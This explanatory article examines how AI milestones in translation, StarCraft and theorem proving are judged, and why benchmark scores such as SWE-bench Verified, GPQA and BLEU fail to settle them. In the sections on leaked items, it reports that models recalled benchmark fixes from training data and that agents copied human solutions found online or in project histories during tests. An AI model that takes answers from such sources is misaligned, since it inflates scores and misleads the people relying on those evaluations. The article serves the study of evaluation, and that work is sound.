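# How AI milestones in translation, games and proof are judged, and why benchmarks miss them

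## How does a benchmark score differ from a milestone?

Some tests of artificial intelligence (AI) are public matches. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Cohn recounts in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*. Far more tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is a number, whereas a milestone is a capability that somebody has described in words, such as translating as well as a bilingual person, beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft, or proving new theorems. People forecast milestones, announce them and argue about them, but a benchmark score seldom settles the argument, because the description usually covers more than the test items do.

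### Basic terms

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. They treat a benchmark as a task and a *metric* that together stand for an ability its makers want to measure. In their example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if an answer agrees with the stored one. A different metric on the same problems would give a different score.

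A benchmark score is a *proxy*, an easy measurement that stands in for what one wants to know. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the bar exam, which is easy to mark and stands in for practising law. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it but lacked the memory and the reliable long reasoning that a lawyer needs. How far one can trust a proxy depends on its *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability in its name. The mathematics exam AIME, for instance, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

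Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the best systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined had saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a clear case of saturation.

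A milestone has no scoring rule, so anyone who wants to forecast it, or to declare that a system has reached it, has to add *resolution criteria*, the stated conditions for counting it as reached. "Beat a top Go player in a five-game match" more or less includes them, since three wins decide the match.

### The 2016 list

In March 2016, *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (Grace, 2016) asked blog readers of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. Grace wanted tasks from many subfields, ranging from nearly possible to very hard, that bore on specific technical problems or on large changes in the world. Grace remarked that the five-game Go match would have been a good entry until recently.

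The finished list of 32 tasks went into a survey of machine-learning researchers that spring, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The survey team invited the people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, about a fifth, responded. Each task went to a random subset of between 24 and 52 people. In December AI Impacts published the wordings in *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), fairly describing them as "relatively well specified", though they still leave plenty of room for argument.

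Three of the entries run as follows:

- For translation, a system has to do about as well as a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". This has to hold for most types of text and for most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
- For StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which play never pauses and neither side can see all of the enemy's forces, a system has to beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen".
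- For mathematics, a system has to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that top journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove".

Respondents forecast when the tasks would become feasible, not when somebody would do them. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get it done within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This criterion is awkward to resolve, since a judge may have to guess at what a lab could do but has not done. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance of feasibility 8 years after 2016 for translation, 6 years after for StarCraft and 43.4 years after for theorems. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about the three tasks again in 2022 and 2023,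 using the same wording.

### Five parts of a milestone

Any such wording has five parts: the *comparison group* (the people the system is compared with), the conditions of the test, its scope, how often the system must succeed, and how much human help it may have.

| Milestone | Comparison group | Conditions | Scope | How often it must succeed | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | People fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation | Open | Most types of text; most popular languages, difficult ones included | Open; the output has to be "about as good" | Open |
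| StarCraft 2 | The best human players | The system works from a video of the screen; speed of play open | StarCraft 2; maps and factions open | At least half the time; number of games open | Open |
| Theorems | No particular people; the standard of top journals "today" | Open | Publishable theorems; fields of mathematics open | "Routinely" | None; the system also chooses the theorems |

More than half of the cells have some kind of gap, and two careful judges can disagree about each one. Filling a gap or changing an entry can change the answer from yes to no.

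The drafts from March 2016 show how changes in wording affect which systems meet a milestone. In Grace's draft, the StarCraft program had to play under "a human-like limit on moves per second", but it could receive information about the game in any way. The final version dropped the speed limit and added the video requirement. A program that watches the screen and clicks faster than any human could therefore meet the final version but not the draft. A program that plays at human speed but takes the positions of visible units straight from the game's software could meet the draft but not the final version. The theorem draft lacked the word "top" and the clause about generating the theorems. A system that reliably proved ordinary publishable results given to it by mathematicians would have met that draft but not the final version. The later surveys kept the word "today", so the same sentence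 referred to the journals of 2016 in 2016 and to those of 2023 in 2023.

For translation, the comparison group makes the biggest difference. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with professional translators of three grades on 1,600 sentences. Other experts marked the errors without knowing who had translated what. A typical junior had a year or two of experience, and a senior had at least ten. On a measure of major errors that took account of their length, GPT-4 scored 3.71, close to the juniors' 3.27 and the middle grade's 3.30 but about twice the seniors' 1.83. The claim that GPT-4 was "as good as a professional translator" was therefore roughly true if the professional was a junior or middle-grade translator, but false if the professional was a senior. The unskilled bilingual of the 2016 wording would presumably do worse than any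 of them, though the study didn't test such people. The model dates from late 2023, so the figures are out of date as a measure of machines, but they still show how much the result depends on the comparison group.

In the same data, GPT-4 matched senior translators between English and Russian but did much worse than them between Chinese and English. A judge who looked only at the Russian results would have declared parity. Between English and Russian, GPT-4 scored 15.82 for accuracy errors against the translators' 15.81, and 14.11 for fluency errors against their 14.16. Between Chinese and English, it scored 29.57 for accuracy errors against their 12.40, and 34.98 for fluency errors against their 7.60.

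The wording of milestones also changes when they are restated, sometimes within a single paper. In the abstract of their 2018 article, Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. The caption of their main chart describes every milestone as matching or surpassing human experts or professionals, but the chart's translation entry refers to an unskilled bilingual. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later scorecard of the forecasts, gives the StarCraft task as beating the best human players and omits the conditions about winning half the games and playing from video.

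### From a score to a verdict

Judging a milestone from a score requires checking each of these parts separately. Grace (2020) did this in *Atari early* for another task on the list, which was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind had just announced that its program Agent57 beat the "human baseline" on all 57 games of a standard benchmark.

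For at least 49 of the games, the human baseline came from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Grace found higher scores online for a few of the games, so the tester was probably not a champion, but the milestone's wording required only a professional tester. Agent57 also seemed to meet the condition of using no game-specific knowledge, under the likely meanings of that vague phrase. The condition "all Atari games" was harder to judge, because hundreds exist and Agent57 had played 57. However, the benchmark's makers had drawn fifty of those games at random from 123 eligible ones, so success on them was decent evidence about the rest. Grace also proposed waiting a few weeks in case the result had a flaw that nobody had noticed yet.

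Although the program had beaten the baseline on every game in the benchmark, Grace concluded only that the task was more likely than not feasible, because each step from the score to the wording involved a judgement. The conclusion relied heavily on the games having been drawn at random. If the makers had picked games that suited the programs of the day, the same 57 wins would have been much weaker evidence.

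### Averages, comparisons and existence claims

People use the word "achieved" for claims that need different evidence. A claim about an AI system may be an average, a comparison with people, or an existence claim, meaning that a system has done something at least once.

A benchmark score is usually an average: over these items, the system got this share right. Its uncertainty depends on the number of items. For a score s, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, Akhtar and colleagues approximate the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) as

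√( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

where n_eff is an effective number of items. By default they set it to the square root of the real number, to keep very large test sets from dominating the results. Suppose the best system scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective number is then about 32, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores comes to about 6 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is a third of that, well within the noise. Their saturation index is exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²), which works out at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the band they label high.

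Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left human baselines out of this calculation because such baselines are often missing or inconsistent. So even a thoroughly saturated benchmark does not show whether machines have matched any particular group of people.

An average also depends on which items went into it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, each accepted only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed on it. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine noun for the nurses in Czech, although the men's record implies that they are men. Czech is one of the difficult languages in the 2016 wording. Yet a low average on a collection of known failures would not refute a milestone about most types of text, any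 more than a high average on easy news stories would establish it. Zouhar and colleagues say they did not build the collection to estimate a typical user's experience.

Comparing a machine with people requires results for both under comparable conditions. A leaderboard that ranks machines against each other gives results only for the machines. Cohn relays related advice from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that a prize for AI should rest on absolute criteria, so that being the best entrant is not enough to win.

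The translation milestone is a loose comparison, because "about as good" might refer to average quality or to the frequency of serious mistakes, and a system can match humans on one but not the other. Zouhar and colleagues note that some researchers claim "layman human parity" for languages with plenty of training text, while the public still regards machine translation as unreliable, possibly because one critical failure is enough to destroy a user's trust. The StarCraft milestone is a more precise comparison, since the game's rules determine the winner and the required win rate is a number. But the standard can change from year to year as new players replace the best ones.

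One good example proves an existence claim, and no number of failures refutes it. Grace and colleagues added such a claim to the 2023 survey. A system receives a list of long-standing open mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". A benchmark can also consist of existence claims. Epoch AI has built one from open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. However, the one example that proves an existence claim may be a fluke or a stunt. Second Thoughts gives the example of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of stories and aphorisms by a simple program called Racter. On a literal reading, it met the milestone of the first published fiction by a machine, but it interested people only because a computer had written it.

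The word "routinely" makes the theorem milestone a repeated existence claim. A single correct proof, even of a famous theorem, would not meet it. The system has to keep succeeding, and somebody has to check each success for correctness, importance and how much of the work the machine did itself. The wording does not specify how many theorems are needed, over what period or across how many fields. The milestone also involves some comparison, because journals would hold the system to the standard they apply to people. Epoch AI recommends arrangements of this kind, in which AI enters practices that people already use to judge one another's work. Its example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

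The survey counted each of the three milestones as "feasible" if a leading lab could, within a year, build a translator, player or prover that fits the description. The forecasts don't require anyone to actually build the system, so its absence is only weak evidence that the milestone isn't feasible. For example, a StarCraft program that plays from video could become feasible without anyone demonstrating it, if no lab chooses to build one.

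## Why do benchmark scores fail to show that a milestone has been reached?

Some of the best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can compare a benchmark's score with a human judgement of the same work. Automatic tests check whether the code works, and the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after it, decide whether to accept the code.

### Proxies

The benchmark in most of these comparisons is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. Each problem begins with an *issue*, a bug report or a request for a change. A model receives the issue and the project's code from before anyone fixed it, and writes a *patch*, a change to that code. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the original human fix, which are hidden from the model.

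METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests of this kind with human review on a small scale. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 issues from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four would each need another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the roughly 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original jobs. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation, faults that the automatic scoring couldn't detect.

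METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. They rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the reported problem.

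METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the 24 points are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But maintainers still look for qualities that the tests do not measure.

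Tests are often only weakly linked to the abilities they are named after. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read the papers behind the 445 benchmarks in their review. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of something that people define in many ways or don't define clearly. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. These figures involve some judgement. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only conference papers, so it missed many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

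### Narrow items

A benchmark can test the right ability and still use items that are easier or tidier than the real task. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from whatever data was readily available, and another 27% took some of theirs that way. Only 17% drew any items at random. Random selection made Agent57's 57 Atari games decent evidence about the other Atari games.

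MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, is hard but narrow. A system receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. When Epoch AI discussed the benchmark, the hardest task that systems could definitely do was to reproduce a program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. That is impressive work, but the system could check its output against the original at any time, and it did not have to work out what users wanted the program to do, as engineers often must.

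Automatic scoring encourages this kind of narrowness. To compare tests with human review, METR had to choose issues whose human authors had written tests, and it warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. Translation benchmarks have a similar problem when they consist of separate sentences. Without the rest of the document, a system can't use the context, but it also can't make the mistake of translating the same term differently on two pages.

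### Leaked items

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, which can include a public benchmark and its answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this kind of contamination, in which OpenAI's model GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to give details of its text and its fix, including line numbers.

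A model can benefit from a leak without reciting an answer. In one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this setting, and the model included it in its solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from the information given. The audit shows that leaks happened and helped, but it does not estimate how many points they added to any model's score.

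Models can also find the answers during the test. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR discarded those runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a later test, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

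One way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Contamination would matter even more for the theorem milestone, because a system that repeats a proof from an obscure paper has not proved anything new.

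### Optimising for the metric

Developers can also inflate a score even if the benchmark hasn't leaked into the training data. If they try many training methods and keep the ones that do best on one benchmark, those methods will improve the score more than the wider ability it is meant to measure. Few developers ignore a benchmark that customers and journalists watch. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified.

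METR points out that developers now train models on large numbers of tasks that a program can mark, rewarding the answers that pass. This should improve performance on such tasks faster than on those a program cannot easily judge, such as writing clear documentation. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks a program can mark, so they would overstate progress even if nobody had trained on the test items.

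Optimising for a metric does less harm when the metric is close to the goal. Training a StarCraft program to win prepares it for what the milestone requires, although a program that has learned to beat particular opponents may lose to others. In translation, the metric is further from the goal, because a program's output can become more similar to a stored human translation without becoming more accurate.

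### Saturation and faulty items

As a benchmark nears saturation, the remaining failures increasingly come from faults in its problems or tests. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to audit 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that were not in the issue description, such as a particular function name, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail.

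That share amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve the faulty problems without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. On that assumption, 80.9% was close to the real ceiling, and a model could score much higher only by guessing well or having seen the answers. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

The audit is also relevant to METR's comparison, which assumed that patches failing the tests were invalid. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but the sample was small and came from three projects. If the tests reject valid patches more often than that, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

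OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit, found that between 15% and 24% were unsolvable as posed.

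Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of these may have had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

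Saturation is a particular problem for milestones defined by a demanding comparison group. If a translation test is so easy that amateurs and senior professionals both score 98%, a machine's score of 98% doesn't show which group it matches. Adding harder items helps only for a while. Before the MirrorCode benchmark came out, AI systems had already mastered many of the early tasks Adamczewski's team created for it. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that it needs much longer ones.

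### Rare and compounding errors

If one translation program misplaces commas in 1% of sentences and another reverses the meaning of medical instructions in 1%, a metric that counts flawed sentences gives them the same score. Rare errors may not appear in the test at all. If a program makes a dangerous error in one sentence out of 1,000, a test of 500 sentences has about a 61% chance of containing none. Even when a test of 500 sentences finds no errors, the result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 170.

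An average score can also rise while a shrinking share of tasks improves. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found this by splitting the average gain across a set of tasks into the share of tasks that improved and the size of the gain on those tasks.

The length of the work matters too. Suppose a program has a 99% chance of translating each sentence flawlessly, and errors in different sentences are independent. The chance that a document of 100 sentences is flawless is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance per sentence rises to 99.9%, the chance for the document rises to about 90%. A gain of less than one percentage point in the sentence score therefore more than doubles the share of documents that need no correction.

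Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. The length at which the chance of success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. Applied to translation, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a sentence is flawless | Average number of flawed sentences in 100 | Chance that all 100 are flawless | Length with an even chance of being flawless |
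|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | about 14 sentences |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | about 69 sentences |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | about 693 sentences |

A benchmark of short items can make progress look slow just when systems are becoming able to do much longer work.

The calculation makes three assumptions: that the success rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers put wrong answers into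 the record of earlier turns, so errors made more errors likely. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

In translation, errors may also cluster in difficult documents. Suppose a system translates 100 documents of 100 sentences each, and 100 sentences in all are flawed. If every document contains one flawed sentence, no document is flawless. If all the flawed sentences are in one document, the other 99 are flawless. If errors occur independently, about 37 documents would be flawless. The sentence score is 99% in all three cases, so finding out how many documents are usable requires testing whole documents.

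### Sudden jumps

Compounding can also make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the metric. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and earns a point only if all ten are right. As a model's accuracy per symbol improves steadily, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply, from 0.1% at 50% accuracy to 11% at 80% and 35% at 90%.

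This probably explains some of the jumps, but there is evidence that it doesn't explain all of them. The 2022 paper had already tried partial-credit metrics on three of its tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a metric for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. Some smooth metrics don't, so a smooth curve may show progress on something other than that ability.

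Partial credit can also be misleading. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it scores well on a metric that gives partial credit, but it is off by 7,000 and useless to someone who needs the sum.

The right metric depends on what the milestone requires. A proof fails if it has one false step that nobody can repair, so an all-or-nothing metric is appropriate. A StarCraft player can make hundreds of small mistakes and still win. A translation with one clumsy sentence may be fine for a holiday brochure but unacceptable in a contract. A smooth metric may still be more useful for forecasting in all three cases, because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is near zero.

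### Answer keys and human baselines

A benchmark needs an answer key or some other way to check answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of the scoring. Exact match works for arithmetic, but a sentence has many good translations. Metrics such as BLEU, which compare a program's output with a stored human translation, can therefore score a good translation poorly. StarCraft has no answer key because the quality of a move depends on the opponent.

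A new theorem has no known proof to put in an answer key. Benchmark makers can get around this by asking for a number that mathematicians have already worked out, as most FrontierMath problems do, but then the result isn't new. Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems does without known answers, but Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, admits that its constraints are "somewhat unnatural", because each problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. Many important theorems would not qualify. The final clause of the 2016 milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems, and no answer key covers that, because a mathematician has to judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

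Benchmarks often lack human results as well. Only 32% of those in the review by Bean and colleagues compared models with a human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers who have a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. A claim of human parity that omits details of the baseline has no definite comparison group.

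Maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human-written patches, so the baseline for judging the models is 68% rather than 100%. The share of model patches that passed the tests was about 35 points higher than the share maintainers accepted, and adjusting for this baseline reduced the gap to 24 points. The conditions were still unequal for humans and models, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised when the projects first merged them.

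### The case for benchmarks

METR explains that people keep using automatic scores because the tests run quickly, need no human reviewer and can be reused on the next model, so anyone can compare this year's systems with last year's. Human review is slow and expensive. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches, which shows that human review is inconsistent.

In Epoch AI's 2026 discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, Burnham calls the present a golden age of benchmarking. Burnham thinks people can use benchmarks to answer a smaller share of their questions about AI than before, but are learning more from them overall. GPQA, a set of science questions, appeared in late 2023 and stayed useful for about two years, through the arrival of models that reason before they answer. Burnham adds that even a saturated benchmark shows that systems can now do tasks of that kind.

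The defence depends on a modest reading of scores. Burnham's rule is that, barring cheating, a high GPQA score shows that a system can answer other self-contained science questions of the same difficulty, and nothing more about its usefulness to a scientist. This is sensible, but it means the score leaves out most of what matters for milestones. Adamczewski adds that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. If told in 2020 that AI would one day answer half of such questions correctly, Adamczewski would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed.

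Another argument for benchmarks is that their scores tend to rise together. If scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning do so, they probably reflect something the tests share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats this agreement as one of two conditions for trusting a group of benchmarks. The other is that tests of one ability should correlate more closely with each other than with tests of different abilities. Epoch AI reports that scores on hard mathematics problems and on simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, correlate strongly with scores on coding and security tasks. This is good evidence of general progress but weaker evidence that the mathematics test measures mathematics in particular. Developers who train for all the popular benchmarks at once could also produce some of this correlation.

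People can forecast benchmark scores more accurately than AI's effects in the world. Epoch AI analysed the predictions of 421 people who took a survey on AI progress in 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts, the median forecast for the end of the year was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. For Cybench, a set of security problems, the median forecast was 62%, which was 20 points too low. Respondents were roughly right about the scores but underestimated how much customers would pay for the systems. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

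A trend in scores can forecast a milestone if the relationship between the two stays stable. If maintainers always accept about half of the patches that pass the tests, the score overstates the acceptance rate but still shows how fast that rate is rising. If developers increasingly train models for the tests, that share will fall, and the forecast will be too early.

We can't tell from METR's data which of these is happening. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a blog post that refits the same data, finds that a flat line predicts the acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year.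 Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and the data stop in 2025.

METR's best-known forecasting tool, the *time horizon*, has a similar weakness. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length was doubling about every seven months. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. With so few tasks, choosing different ones can noticeably change the estimate.

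Benchmark makers can respond by making the test more like the milestone. Cognition, which sells coding agents, describes a set of 150 programming tasks in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers helped build it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' own criteria, including style and the project's conventions. A patch fails if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. According to Cognition, the benchmark wrongly passes bad patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Cognition says each task took 40 hours of work, which comes to about 6,000 hours for the whole set.

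## How were the first claims of human-level translation made and tested?

In 2002 a team at IBM introduced BLEU, a fast, reusable automatic score for translations. Developers relied on it for years to decide whether a new system improved on the last one, but by 2018 the best systems had become too good to judge with BLEU. That year a team at Microsoft used human raters instead and announced that its system had reached *human parity*, meaning that its output was as good as professional translators' work. Other researchers re-tested this claim and some similar ones from 2019, and rejected most of them. Newer systems have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the results now matter mainly for what they showed about testing.

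### BLEU

BLEU's standard is a stored human translation, which researchers call the *reference translation*. The metric counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n words in a row. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Without it, a program could score well by translating only the words it was most likely to get right. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

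Suppose the reference is "The talks ended without a deal on Friday", and two programs produce these translations:

- "The talks ended with a deal on Friday" gets the outcome backwards. But it shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 runs of four. Its BLEU score is 50.
- "On Friday the negotiations broke up with no agreement" is correct. It shares three words and one pair with the reference but no run of three, so p₃ is zero and its BLEU score is 0.

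In practice, researchers pool the counts from a whole test set, so scores of 0 are rare and much of the chance variation averages out. This made BLEU a reasonable guide when programs still got many words wrong, but it is a poor one when the differences between systems are smaller than those between two good translations.

This happened at Microsoft. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, calculated BLEU for their best system and for Google Translate against three English versions of the same Chinese news:

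| Reference translation | Google Translate | Microsoft's research system |
|---|---|---|
| The one supplied with the test set | 33.56 | 28.07 |
| Google Translate's output, corrected by people | 46.97 | 29.90 |
| A new human translation, made from scratch | 17.70 | 20.70 |

Google Translate scored highest on two of the three references, yet human raters gave it an average of 54.1 out of 100, compared with 69.0 for Microsoft's system. Its lead in the second row is expected because people made that reference from its output. Hassan and colleagues also noticed that people hired to write reference translations often start from an online translator's output, which may explain its lead in the first row.

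### Microsoft's claim

Hassan and colleagues therefore defined a machine as having reached parity if people's ratings of its translations do not differ significantly from ratings of human translations of the same texts. A difference is usually called *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

The test set was 2,001 sentences of news from the 2017 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Microsoft paid a translation company for a new human translation to compare with the machine's. Bilingual crowd workers, hired online for small tasks, saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. They used a slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. Microsoft mixed in some deliberately damaged translations and threw out the ratings of workers who failed to give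 them lower scores.

In the main result, Microsoft's system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, a difference that was not significant. Each average came from at least 1,827 ratings by crowd workers, but these covered only about 200 sentences, which were rated repeatedly. Microsoft ran the test once on each of three other samples from the same set, and the human translation scored higher on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was significant, so the machine had reached parity every time by the team's definition.

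Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. They also published the translations and ratings, which allowed other researchers to check the claim quickly.

### Why a tie does not show equality

If a test finds no significant difference, there may be no difference, or the test may have been too weak to find it. For example, Microsoft's raters also scored the corrected version of Google Translate's output. In the second and third rounds of rating, this version did not differ significantly from Microsoft's systems, so the two were on a par by the team's definition. When the team pooled all three rounds, which gave three times as many ratings of the same translations, the difference became significant. With few enough ratings, almost any competent system would reach parity by this definition.

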